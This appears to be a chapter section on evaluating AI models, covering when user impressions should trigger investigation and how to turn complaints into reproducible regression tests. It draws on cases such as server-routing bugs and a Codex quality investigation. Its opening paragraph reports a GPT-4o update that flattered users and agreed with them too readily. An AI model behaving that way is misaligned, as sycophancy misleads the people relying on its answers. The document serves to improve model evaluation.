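A test can only find a failure somebody thought to look for, which is the strongest argument for taking impressions seriously. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says its offline tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in live experiments seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Willison (2025) argues that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its test results over those testers' impressions.

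Users can also notice a fault that is severe for a few people but tiny on average. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes such a case from August and September 2025, in which a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. If the same share of the shop's trials were affected and all of them failed, the success rate would fall by less than one percentage point, too little for its 200 tasks to detect reliably. But an affected user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so that user could have a bad experience all day.

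A routine change on 29 August then raised the share of misdirected requests to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, while others saw normal performance. Two further bugs affected different models on different dates, which made the reports look contradictory. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Reports that described specific changes in behaviour helped Anthropic's engineers find the bugs.

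### Why impressions shouldn't choose the model

These cases are easy to remember because the complaints were right. People also complain when little or nothing has changed, as the votes on Chatbot Arena suggest. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that its coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline, but did find several small ones and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged. A company that dropped Codex over the complaints would have been reacting to a problem that was mostly smaller than it seemed.

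People's impressions also conflict with each other. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers had doubts, but users in the live experiment liked the model. In hindsight, OpenAI should have listened to the testers, but that was much less clear beforehand. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. A company that rejected every model that made a single tester uneasy would reject many good ones.

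It makes sense to start an investigation based on an impression, and even to delay a release for a few days, but not to choose between the models that way. If several of the shop's employees say the candidate seems careless with returning customers, the engineers should look into the complaint before sending the candidate more traffic. They shouldn't go back to the incumbent just because more employees prefer it, unless the complaint is about a serious harm.

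### How to turn a complaint into a test

The first step is to record enough to reproduce the complaint. An entry should include:

- the transcript and the database records, with the time
- the model that answered, the harness version and the reasoning effort
- whether the conversation was new or resumed, and how long it was
- what the employee expected and what happened instead

Logs are useful only if they are kept long enough. In the discussion of the Claude Code analysis, its author warned that the software deletes session logs after 20 days by default, so users who hadn't changed the setting had only their memories for comparison.

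Complaints alone don't show how common a problem is, so the shop should also have employees grade a few randomly chosen conversations each week. This grading matters more for an agent that works unattended. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user saying that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

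Next, the engineers look for circumstances that the complaints share. Suppose 12 employees report that the candidate "forgets things", and nine of the 12 conversations had resumed after a break of more than an hour. Only 20% of all conversations include such a break, so the engineers would expect about two or three among the 12. If breaks were unrelated to the problem, fewer than one in 10,000 samples of 12 conversations would include nine or more with one. The engineers will probably have checked many circumstances before finding this one, so they should treat it as a strong lead and confirm it on new cases.

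The engineers can then write a test. A customer gives the order number for the $80 kettle, leaves for two hours and returns to ask for the refund. The trial passes if the agent refunds the right order without asking for the number again. The engineers run both models with and without the break, several times each, in the version of the harness that customers use. If both models fail only after the break, the harness is probably at fault. If only the candidate fails, and only after the break, it may need a different way of storing the conversation. If the candidate fails equally often without the break, the engineers' explanation is wrong.

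A good test should fail on the version that people complained about and pass once the engineers have fixed the problem. They can then add the test to the regression suite but, like other tasks collected from failures, it shouldn't count towards the overall comparison of the two models.

Some complaints won't lead to a reproducible fault. If the candidate passes all of 100 trials under the recorded settings, its failure rate under those settings is probably below 3%. The engineers should keep the complaint's entry in case a later complaint reveals a condition they left out.

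When employees say that the current model has got worse, the shop can also check whether the employees' standards have changed. The engineers rerun some old tasks, mix the new answers with those saved last year, and ask employees to grade them all blind. If the old and new answers get equally low grades, the employees have probably become harder to please. If only the new answers get low grades, something in the model or the harness has probably changed, and the engineers should look for the change before they compare the current model with another.
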